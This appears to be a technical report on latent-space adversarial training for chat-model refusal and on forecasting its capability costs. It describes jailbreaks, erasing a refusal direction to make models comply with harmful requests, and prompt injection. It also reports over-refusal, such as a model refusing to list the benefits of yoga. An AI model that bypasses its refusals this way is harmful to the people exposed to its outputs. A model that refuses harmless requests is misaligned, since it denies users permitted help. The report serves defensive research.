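# Predicting the capability costs of latent-space adversarial training from vision robustness theory

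## What latent adversarial training does to a language model

Latent adversarial training is a method for making a language model harder to trick into harmful answers. A developer takes a finished chat model, alters its internal activations so that it begins to comply with a harmful request, and trains it to refuse anyway. The method descends from adversarial training, which researchers developed for image classifiers. Classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. A body of theory explains when and why this happens, and it might be a reasonable starting point for predicting how much capability a language model would lose through latent adversarial training.

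### Refusal and where it sits in the model

Companies fine-tune their chat models (train them further on a comparatively small set of examples) to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from such a model anyway. Some jailbreaks are strings that a program optimises against one particular model. Others are in plain language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that translating a request or putting it in the past tense can be enough.

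A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's embedding, and this list is the starting value of a running vector known as the residual stream. Every layer reads the running vectors and adds two updates to them. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network:

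$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the two updates. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The values of these vectors on a given prompt are called the model's activations, or latent states.

Refusal leaves a clear trace in them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

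$$r^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}} h^{(l)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}} h^{(l)}$$

This difference is called the refusal direction, or refusal feature. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it on harmless prompts, the models refused those too. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Refusal probably involves more than this one direction, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. But in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that erasing just one direction made harmful answers far more frequent in four models.

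### From perturbed images to perturbed activations

An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that a person would hardly notice it, but which makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard defence its mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

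The network's weights are $\theta$, the input and its correct label are $x$ and $y$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than the radius $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the loss under that perturbation as small as possible.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by computing how the loss changes with $\delta$ and taking repeated small steps in the direction that increases it. If a step leaves the permitted radius, PGD moves $\delta$ back to the nearest permitted point. There is good reason to trust the result for image networks, because Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single images and it ended at nearly the same loss each time.

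Unlike a pixel, which can change by a fraction, a token can only be replaced by another token, so a program that looks for the worst prompt has to try discrete substitutions, which is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, a method that searches over real tokens, takes 299 times as much computation to train with as the paper's own method, which perturbs continuous numbers inside the model.

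Perturbing hidden layers was also an idea from vision. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) did it to image networks, as a way to improve ordinary training as well as robustness. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, carried it over to language models of up to seven billion parameters. Cut the network at some layer. Call the part before the cut $f$, a feature extractor that turns the input into activations, and call the rest $g$, which turns activations into an output. The perturbation goes in between:

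$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Casper and colleagues hypothesize that hidden layers hold more abstract concepts than the input does, so a small perturbation there can trigger failures that a search over inputs would miss. They do not expect real attackers to alter the hidden layers directly, however, and some of the perturbed states are ones that no real input produces. Training against those states may add protection that nobody needs. To limit this, they clip each perturbed activation to the range that occurs in the current batch of examples.

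### Pushing towards compliance, training towards refusal

The attack in the last formula is untargeted: it makes the correct answer less likely, whatever comes out instead. With refusal, the developer knows which failure to fear. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore use a targeted attack, which makes one particular harmful answer likely. Each training example holds a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$ and a harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$. Writing $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the search looks for a $\delta$ within the radius that minimises

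$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(y_{\text{harm}}) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The training step then keeps that $\delta$ in place and changes the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(y_{\text{ref}}) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(y_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

The first term of the defence, the "towards" loss, falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The second, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. The perturbation is applied only to the prompt tokens.

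In the min-max problem of the image literature, the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. Here the attack and the training use separate losses that are nearly, but not exactly, opposite. The difference is larger in the version of Xhonneux and colleagues, where the attack only raises the probability of the harmful answer while the training also raises the probability of the refusal. A theorem about the worst case of a single loss therefore does not apply without modification.

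Neither term of the defence involves harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request whatsoever would do very well on both. Something else has to hold the model's ordinary behaviour in place, and that is the job of the retain loss. In its simplest form it is ordinary fine-tuning on good answers to harmless requests. The other common form penalises any drift away from the original model, with weights $\theta_0$:

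$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmless}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Sheshadri and colleagues always compute the retain loss without an attack and add it to the defence loss.

The collapse into universal refusal is a practical danger. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2's developers found they needed a term of this kind to prevent it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes latent adversarial training as dependent on extensive fine-tuning with large harmless datasets to make up for lost usefulness. This claim favors the paper's own method, but the formulas support it. Xhonneux and colleagues also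 tested an objective that needs no harmless dataset because it builds closeness to the original model into the main loss.

### Three variants

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, places the perturbation at the very first stage, on the token embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective compactly. With $E(x)$ for the embeddings of the prompt, $\delta^*$ for the perturbation that the search found and $\alpha$ for a weight, it is

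$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The fraction holds the towards and away losses, and the last term is the retain loss.

Latent adversarial training in the narrower sense (LAT) perturbs the residual stream at hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers at once usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four, evenly spaced. To make two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, resistant to jailbreaks, they combined LAT with the embedding attack. They also trained a version of Llama 2 7B with the embedding attack alone, and the difference between its two versions shows what perturbing the hidden layers adds. They report no such comparison for Llama 3 8B.

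Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, drop the search altogether. They compared four kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them shift a harmful prompt's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, so that the prompt comes to resemble a harmless one. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) imitates the shift. In full, the operation removes whatever lies along the refusal direction and puts the average value for harmless prompts in its place:

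$$h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h + \bar r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. For speed, the training objective leaves out the last term and simply subtracts the difference vector $r$. That moves the average harmful prompt exactly onto the average harmless one, though individual prompts still differ from each other as much as before. The perturbation is active about half of the time, and Yu and colleagues recompute $r$ every four steps because fine-tuning keeps changing the activations.

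They regard this as an approximation to the worst perturbation because the refusal direction from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors of the same length. But random vectors are a weak baseline in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search might well find a more damaging perturbation.

| | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the perturbation | Token embeddings | Residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Residual stream in about the last three quarters of the layers |
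| How training obtains it | Gradient search, 10 steps | Gradient search | Subtraction of the refusal direction |
| Limit on its size | Radius per token, 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding size | Separate radius per layer, chosen by trial | No radius; the gap between the two averages fixes the size |
| Retain loss | Fine-tuning on harmless chats | Fine-tuning on harmless chats, or KL | Fine-tuning on harmless chats and 150 harmless prompts that look risky |
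| Forward and backward passes (ordinary fine-tuning = 1 and 1) | 11 and 11 | 11 and 11 | 1.5 and 1 |

The row on size matters most for a forecast. In image models, a larger radius $\epsilon$ generally means a larger loss of accuracy, so one would want $\epsilon$ in the formula. But ReFAT has no $\epsilon$, and Hu and colleagues, who use a recent form of CAT with a KL retain loss, set the radius to infinity and limit the attack only by the number of search steps.

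### What the model might lose

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust classifiers were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Casper and colleagues cited this kind of loss as a reason developers may not use adversarial training even where it helps. For the same reason, a company whose chat model gets mostly harmless requests would want to know how large the loss would be before paying for the training run.

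For a classifier, "the loss" is one number, but a language model can get worse in at least three ways, which don't necessarily occur together.

Latent adversarial training can make a language model lose knowledge or reasoning ability, so that it answers fewer exam-style questions correctly. *SecPO* (2026) used training of this type, applied in embedding space, against a related problem called prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains planted instructions. In one set-up, the score on a test of knowledge and reasoning was 45.2% with five search steps and 25.9% with ten.

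The model can also keep its knowledge but write vaguer, less helpful or less coherent answers. Multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to catching this.

The model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. This is the effect that most closely resembles a classifier's clean error, since the model in effect misclassifies a harmless prompt. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Those models had very different training histories, however, and the two rates could still move together within one training run. A forecast has to estimate over-refusal separately from harmful compliance.

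### Where language models depart from the image setting

Refusal training differs from the vision setting in four ways that make it harder to base predictions on the vision results. Any of these differences could mean that a condition of a particular theorem no longer holds.

Latent-space adversarial training attacks the model only on harmful prompts. An image classifier, by contrast, has to keep its answer stable on every kind of picture in its training set, so it must be both robust and accurate on the same inputs. Hu and colleagues describe the aims as different in kind. Classifiers are trained for label invariance, while language models are trained for output safety, which means producing no harmful content whatever the prompt. Since latent-space adversarial training doesn't require robustness on harmless requests, any damage there must come indirectly, through weights that the model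 uses for both kinds of prompt.

Latent adversarial training starts from a pretrained language model, whereas much of the vision work concerns networks that learn their task and their robustness together, from the same examples. Yu and colleagues make a single pass over about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples. Like Xhonneux and colleagues, they train only LoRA adapters, a small set of extra weights. A capability cost in this setting is mostly damage to abilities the model already had. That should be easier to avoid than a failure to learn, because the retain loss can use the original model as a reference.

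A language model outputs text, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and that label is either right or wrong. Refusals and good answers can both be worded in many ways, yet the training loss usually rewards one given wording. In the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, the safe answer was always the same short apology. Theorems about the error rate of a two-class classifier may describe the choice between refusing and complying, but they are less useful for predicting the quality of the text that follows.

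The last difference is that training changes the space being perturbed, because the feature extractor $f$ depends on the weights, while pixel space stays fixed. In principle, a network could weaken an attack of fixed radius by making its activations larger, without becoming more robust in any useful sense. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the space shifts. It compared three versions of Llama 2 7B and measured how the activations for harmful and harmless instructions differ. After LAT, the two leading components accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences, against roughly 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training. This result covers only one small model and one choice of layer. But if the geometry of refusal changes this much, the same $\epsilon$ does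 not describe the same perturbation at the start and end of training.

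## What to measure, and the losses reported so far

Published estimates of how much usefulness a model loses in latent-space adversarial training range from almost none to most of it. The training runs differed, but a good part of the range comes from which test the researchers used, which model they compared against, and how robust the trained model had become. A forecast has to specify these three things before anyone can check it.

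### What each test can detect

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Test software usually counts the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. With this method, the model doesn't write anything, so it can't refuse, and a model that had become useless in conversation could still score well.

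MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test written answers. In MT-Bench, a strong language model grades answers to 80 open-ended questions. AlpacaEval consists of 805 ordinary instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. A length-controlled version corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. A refusal will nearly always lose, as will a rambling or confused answer, so a lower win rate doesn't show what went wrong.

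Win rates also depend heavily on the reference and the judge. Fu and Wang's unmodified Llama 3 8B won 86% of the time against Davinci003, an old OpenAI model, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. In *SecPO*, Llama 3.1 8B won only 23.7% of the time against GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Ten-point losses in these two setups are therefore not equivalent.

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 hand-written safe prompts designed to catch overcautious models (*AdversariaLLM*, 2025). *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", a harmless question about computers. XSTest pairs such prompts with unsafe ones, so a model can't do well on both halves by always complying or always refusing. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a larger test of the same kind, with 1,000 automatically generated prompts.

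Papers differ in what they count as a refusal. The evaluation code behind *CLEAR* (2026) checks whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and treats everything else as full compliance, including gibberish and polite changes of subject. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* instead uses a language model as the judge. It has a separate category for indirect refusals, which decline the request but offer an alternative, and counts these as refusals too. It compares the resulting refusal rate with the original model's rate rather than with zero, because ordinary chat models already refuse many prompts of this kind.

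### Choosing the baseline

The obvious comparison is with the model as it was before training. However, that comparison also picks up the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, such as new chat data and extra practice at refusing. A vision researcher would compare an adversarially trained classifier with one that had learned from the same images without perturbations. The closest equivalent for a chat model is plain refusal training, which uses the same harmful prompts, refusals and retain data but sets the perturbation to zero. If $U$ is the score on some test, the total cost splits into two parts:

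$$U_{\text{untouched}}-U_{\text{LAT}} \;=\; \underbrace{(U_{\text{untouched}}-U_{\text{refusal training}})}_{\text{cost of learning to refuse more}} \;+\; \underbrace{(U_{\text{refusal training}}-U_{\text{LAT}})}_{\text{cost of the perturbation}}$$

Plain refusal training is the fairer baseline for testing a prediction from the vision theory, because the theory concerns the effect of the perturbation. A company deciding whether to release the model, however, cares about the total capability loss.

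Sheshadri and colleagues trained such a baseline, repeating each method with three random seeds. For Llama 2 7B, the direction of LAT's effect depends on the baseline. The untouched model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, compared with 93.6% after plain refusal training and 96.2% after LAT. LAT therefore scored 1.4 points below the untouched model and 2.6 points above plain refusal training. The standard error on the refusal-training figure is 3.5 points, so the gain over refusal training may well be chance, but there is no sign here that the perturbation itself made the model refuse more.

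The apparent benefit of LAT also depends on the baseline. GCG, an attack that appends an automatically optimised string to the prompt, succeeded 19.7% of the time against Llama 3 8B with no further training. Plain refusal training cut this to 3.9%, and LAT reduced it further to 0.9%.

Hu and colleagues compare CAT only with the untouched model, but another of their experiments gives an idea of how much the perturbation itself contributes. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to many rewordings of harmful prompts, which a second language model generates. They also trained Llama 3 8B on these rewordings without perturbing the embeddings. The untouched model complied with 66.0% of the XSTest prompts. Training on the rewordings alone lowered this to 53.6%, and the full method lowered it to 46.4%.

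The reported XSTest scores are all exact multiples of 1/250, which fits a count over the 250 safe prompts. On that count, the model answered 49 fewer prompts after training with the perturbation and 31 fewer after training without it, so the perturbation accounts for only 18 of the lost answers. This split is rough because it comes from single training runs on a small test, but attributing the whole drop to the perturbation would overstate its effect by a factor of almost three.

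### Llama 3 8B under different tests

Several of the experiments use Llama 3 8B, so different tests can be compared on roughly the same model. All figures below are percentages, except the MT-Bench grades, which are rescaled from 0 to 100. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

| Test | Untouched | Refusal training | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Sheshadri and colleagues | 63.8 | 63.9 | – | 61.3 |
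| MMLU, Hu and colleagues | 63.8 | – | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, Hu and colleagues | 53.0 | – | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| MT-Bench, one turn, Sheshadri and colleagues | 83.9 | 83.6 | – | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, Sheshadri and colleagues | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 99.8 |
| XSTest compliance, Hu and colleagues | 66.0 | – | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, Fu and Wang | 86.0 | – | 45.7 | – |

(Fu and Wang call their model Llama 3 8B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another.)

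The LAT column is the most instructive because Hu and colleagues tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, instead of training their own. The two teams' MMLU scores for it agree to within the standard error of 0.9 points, but it answered 99.8% of harmless requests in one test and 44.4% in another.

These tests differ in both their prompts and their scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and the untouched model answered every one. A test that easy may not detect a moderate increase in caution. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed any refusal worded differently. Hu and colleagues say only that they followed XSTest's standard protocol. Neither team scored the same set of answers both ways, which would have separated the effect of the scoring from that of the prompts.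 The difficulty of the prompts probably matters a lot, since the two tests were already 34 points apart on the untouched model.

XSTest consists entirely of prompts that look suspicious, which most users rarely write, so its results don't show that the trained model refuses more than half of what people ask it. The test is sensitive to shifts in the boundary between refusing and complying, and is best used to detect them. Predicting how often users would be refused also requires knowing how common such borderline requests are.

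Scores on knowledge benchmarks fell much less. CAT lowered MMLU by 0.1 points and ARC-Challenge by 1.0, while the LAT model lost 1.9 and 4.5. The two models came from different teams with different training settings, so the hidden-layer perturbations may not be the cause of this difference. Sheshadri and colleagues made a direct comparison on Llama 2 7B, with mixed results. Adding hidden-layer perturbations to the embedding attack lowered MT-Bench from 62.2 to 58.6 but raised both MMLU and compliance with harmless requests.

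Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT for purposes other than refusal, each time comparing it with the same method without LAT. When they removed backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), the MMLU loss was mostly under one point. When they made a model forget the Harry Potter books, MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. When they removed dangerous knowledge, MMLU fell by 1.2 points with one method and rose with another. Together with the refusal results, this suggests that a loss of zero to three MMLU points is a sensible first guess for LAT in models of this size, provided that training includes something like their retain loss.

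### Why CAT looked so much worse on AlpacaEval

Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT, each for 60 steps at a perturbation radius of 0.05. Every model lost usefulness, but by very different amounts. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, the loss in percentage points, and how often the GCG attack still succeeded after training, averaged over five attempts per prompt.

| Model | Untouched | After CAT | Loss | Loss with stricter cut-offs | GCG success after CAT |
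|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 3.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 40.2 | 53.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 22.2 | 25.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, CAT barely changed Llama 3 8B's MMLU score, while here it cut the model's win rate almost in half. The results differ partly because MMLU doesn't measure refusals or writing quality. The training also differed, in ways described in the two papers' appendices.

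The retain losses were different. Fu and Wang fine-tuned on the answers in UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which pulls the model towards answers that aren't its own. Hu and colleagues used a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is better when the retain data are of poor quality compared with the model, and in their experience it preserved the abilities of stronger models better. Hu and colleagues chose it because it also did better in preliminary experiments. The retain loss can't explain the differences between the six models in Fu and Wang's table, though, because it was the same for all of them.

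A more technical difference lies in the loss cut-offs. CAT's away loss is the logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer, which has no lower limit. Training could go on reducing it forever, long after the harmful answer had become vanishingly unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut each loss off at a threshold $c$:

$$\tilde L = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } L > c\\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L & \text{if } L \le c\end{cases}$$

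Below the threshold, the slope is a thousand times smaller, so training almost stops pushing the loss lower. Their thresholds were 0.5 for the towards loss and −5 for the away loss. Fu and Wang found that these did too much damage and relaxed them to 1 and −3, so that the slope dropped earlier in training. This raised Vicuna's score by 13 points and Qwen's by 6, but it made almost no difference to Llama 2 and lowered Llama 3's score by nearly 7. Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds altogether and still saw no loss on MMLU, perhaps because the KL penalty had the same effect.

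Fu and Wang also let training change the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers. Changing the embedding of a common word affects every prompt that contains it, harmful or not. This could plausibly cause general damage, but they did not test this by running the same training with the embeddings frozen. Their proposed remedy, a penalty on the embedding matrix, restored much of Vicuna's win rate but made Llama 3 worse.

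Were the models refusing, or were they writing badly? Fu and Wang don't report how many AlpacaEval instructions each model refused, but it's possible to work out how many it would take. Suppose that a refusal always loses and that every other answer is as good as before. If the model refuses a share $r$ of the instructions, then

$$W_{\text{after}} = (1-r)\,W_{\text{before}}, \qquad r = 1-\frac{W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{before}}}$$

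Refusals alone would explain the results if Qwen refused 15% of ordinary instructions, Llama 2 22%, Gemma 35%, Llama 3 47%, Vicuna 52% and Mistral 83%. These figures are approximate because the length correction complicates the win rate. For comparison, CAT in Hu and colleagues' experiment reduced the number of XSTest prompts that Llama 3 answered by 30%, and those prompts are designed to provoke refusals. It would be surprising if Llama 3 refused 47% of everyday instructions, unless Fu and Wang's training was far harsher, so the text probably got worse as well. Counting the refusals in the saved answers would be an easy way to check.

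### Damage that has nothing to do with refusing

The prompt-injection experiment in SecPO is useful because it trains the model to ignore planted instructions, not to refuse. For each training example, SecPO inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the planted text and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model obey that text. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one while keeping the model near its starting point. The comparison model was trained the same way, but with ordinary text attacks.

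| Where the embeddings went | Steps | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attacks only | – | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| Scattered through the planted text | 5 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| | 10 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Between sentences | 5 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| | 10 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| At the end | 5 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
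| | 10 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 | 2.2 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Going from five steps to ten lowered the MMLU-Pro score most when the embeddings were placed between sentences. The score also fell in the other two cases, by about five and eight points.

With five steps, the model's AlpacaEval2 win rate fell by four to six points, while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. With ten steps, the win rate fell only slightly further, but the MMLU-Pro score dropped sharply. A developer who measured only MMLU-Pro would have missed the loss at five steps.

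In this experiment the model had to write out its reasoning before answering each MMLU-Pro question, and software then extracted its final choice. A model that still knew the facts but lost track of its reasoning partway through would fail. The result is therefore not strictly comparable with that of Hu and colleagues, whose MMLU scores held steady with 20 attack steps and no effective radius. Still, their steady scores mean that the number of steps alone can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues used a separate retain loss on harmless chats, whereas the DPO loss keeps the model near the original only on the training examples, all of which contain an injection. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

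These results may be the best available hint about reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. There appear to be no published measurements of LAT or CAT on such models. The adversarially trained models in the experiments described here have at most 14 billion parameters, except for one 27-billion-parameter model in SecPO, which was trained on text attacks and had its reasoning switched off. If slight damage to each written step adds up, a reasoning model could lose more than its MMLU score suggests. Results on GSM8K, which also requires several written steps, give mixed support for this. Scores fell by 13 points in the worst case and by only about three in the other two.

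Other papers from 2026 add limited evidence. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports a utility score of only 0.13 for LAT on Llama 2 and a significant loss for CAT. The LAT score comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and it is hard to reconcile with the results of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose LAT version of Llama 2 still answered 96% of harmless requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) has a more useful design because it compares LAT, ReFAT and DAT on harmless prompts near the safety boundary and on AlpacaEval 2.0 as well as on jailbreaks, so it can detect losses that jailbreak tests alone would miss.

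### Comparing models at equal robustness

A weak defence is usually cheap. To compare two training methods, or to compare a method's effects on two models, one should ask what each costs at the same level of protection. For a chosen attack success rate $s$, the cost could be defined as

$$C(s) \;=\; U_{\text{refusal training}} \;-\; \max_{\text{settings with ASR}\,\le\, s} U$$

Each point on this curve comes from training models with many settings, keeping those that hold attack success to $s$ or below, and taking the most useful of them. Hu and colleagues did something close to this for Llama 3 8B, varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps and plotting XSTest compliance against robustness to one kind of attack. At a compliance level close to the original model's, DAT was still about as robust as earlier methods. Most other papers report one model per method, which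 gives only one point on the curve.

Even single points can be informative. CAT and DAT left Llama 3 8B with the same score, 46.4%, on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. But Hu and colleagues found that at least one of their five kinds of attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests for CAT and 36% for DAT. In SecPO, after training with ten steps, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time whether the embeddings went between sentences or at the end, but the MMLU-Pro scores differed by 13 points. Training on plain text lowered attack success to 1.8% with no loss on MMLU-Pro. This result probably overstates the method's robustness, since models trained this way break down against attackers who adapt to them.

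In Fu and Wang's table, the three models that resisted GCG best after training, with attack success rates below 13%, lost between 40 and 75 points. The other three, on which GCG still succeeded 18% to 24% of the time, lost only 14 to 22. The radius was the same for all six, but they ended up with different levels of robustness, so some of the spread in losses may reflect how far each model moved along its own trade-off curve. Another possible explanation is that the models with the largest losses had started refusing almost everything, which would reduce both GCG's success rate and their usefulness.

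The measured success rate of an attack depends on the grader and the number of attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks on untouched Llama 3 8B with two automatic graders and got success rates of 19.7% and 59.6%. When Fu and Wang attacked Vicuna after CAT, GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in five tries on 31% of the prompts. A comparison at equal robustness only makes sense if it uses the same attacks, number of tries and grader throughout.

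### Predicting one model's loss from another's

In Hu and colleagues' results, CAT lowered the XSTest score of Llama 3 8B by 19.6 points and that of Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another company, by 20.4 points. A developer who used Llama's loss to predict Qwen's would have been off by only 0.8 points on this benchmark.

There are reasons to distrust this success. With only 250 prompts, each measured drop has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, so the close agreement is partly luck. Hu and colleagues also tuned their settings on CAT and gave the two models different weights for the towards and away losses, which may have steered both models to a similar balance between safety and helpfulness. The prediction also fails for the other two methods they tested on both models. With DAT, Llama dropped 19.6 points and Qwen 28.4. With MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with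 attacks on real tokens, the drops were 20.4 and 36.0.

Fu and Wang's six models are a harder test because they all had the same radius and settings. If each model's loss is predicted from the average of the other five, the average error is 20 points. For Mistral, the predicted loss is 27 points, but the actual loss was 75.

No obvious feature of the models before adversarial training would have predicted the losses better. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are nearly the same size, and they started with almost identical win rates (about 91%) and similar vulnerability to attack (GCG success rates of 75% and 71%). After adversarial training, their win rates were 61 points apart. Model family doesn't help much either, since Llama 3 lost twice as much as Llama 2.

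The attacks may have been less equal than they look. Xhonneux and colleagues set their radius as a fraction of the model's average embedding length. Fu and Wang's formulas limit each token's perturbation to an absolute length of 0.05, and if their code does the same, models with short embeddings faced a much stronger attack. Dividing 0.05 by each model's average embedding length would show whether the models that lost the most also faced the largest relative perturbations.

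## Checking whether robust refusal and accuracy conflict at all

Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training may be recoverable with more data or better settings. But some of the loss may be unavoidable, if the best possible robust classifier makes more mistakes on clean inputs than the best possible ordinary one. Theorists isolate the unavoidable part by assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Their results can apply to refusal if we treat the chat model as a classifier that uses the activations at some layer to sort prompts into harmful ones, which it refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers.

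### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which nobody can avoid the conflict. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

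With $p=0.95$, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is nearly all noise, with a normal distribution whose variance is 1 and whose mean is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct label. But averaging these features cancels most of the noise. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time, so a classifier has to rely on the weak features to be more than 95% accurate.

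The adversary can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=2\eta$, it can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The first feature hardly changes, because $2\eta$ is much smaller than 1.

Take any classifier at all. Let $u$ be its error rate on clean examples whose first feature is right, and $v$ its error rate on clean examples whose first feature is wrong. Its clean error is

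$$pu+(1-p)v$$

Now consider an attacked example whose first feature is right. Its weak features point to the wrong label, so it looks just like a clean example of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right exactly when it would get that clean example wrong, which happens with probability $v$. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked example with a wrong first feature right with probability $u$. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

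$$pv+(1-p)u$$

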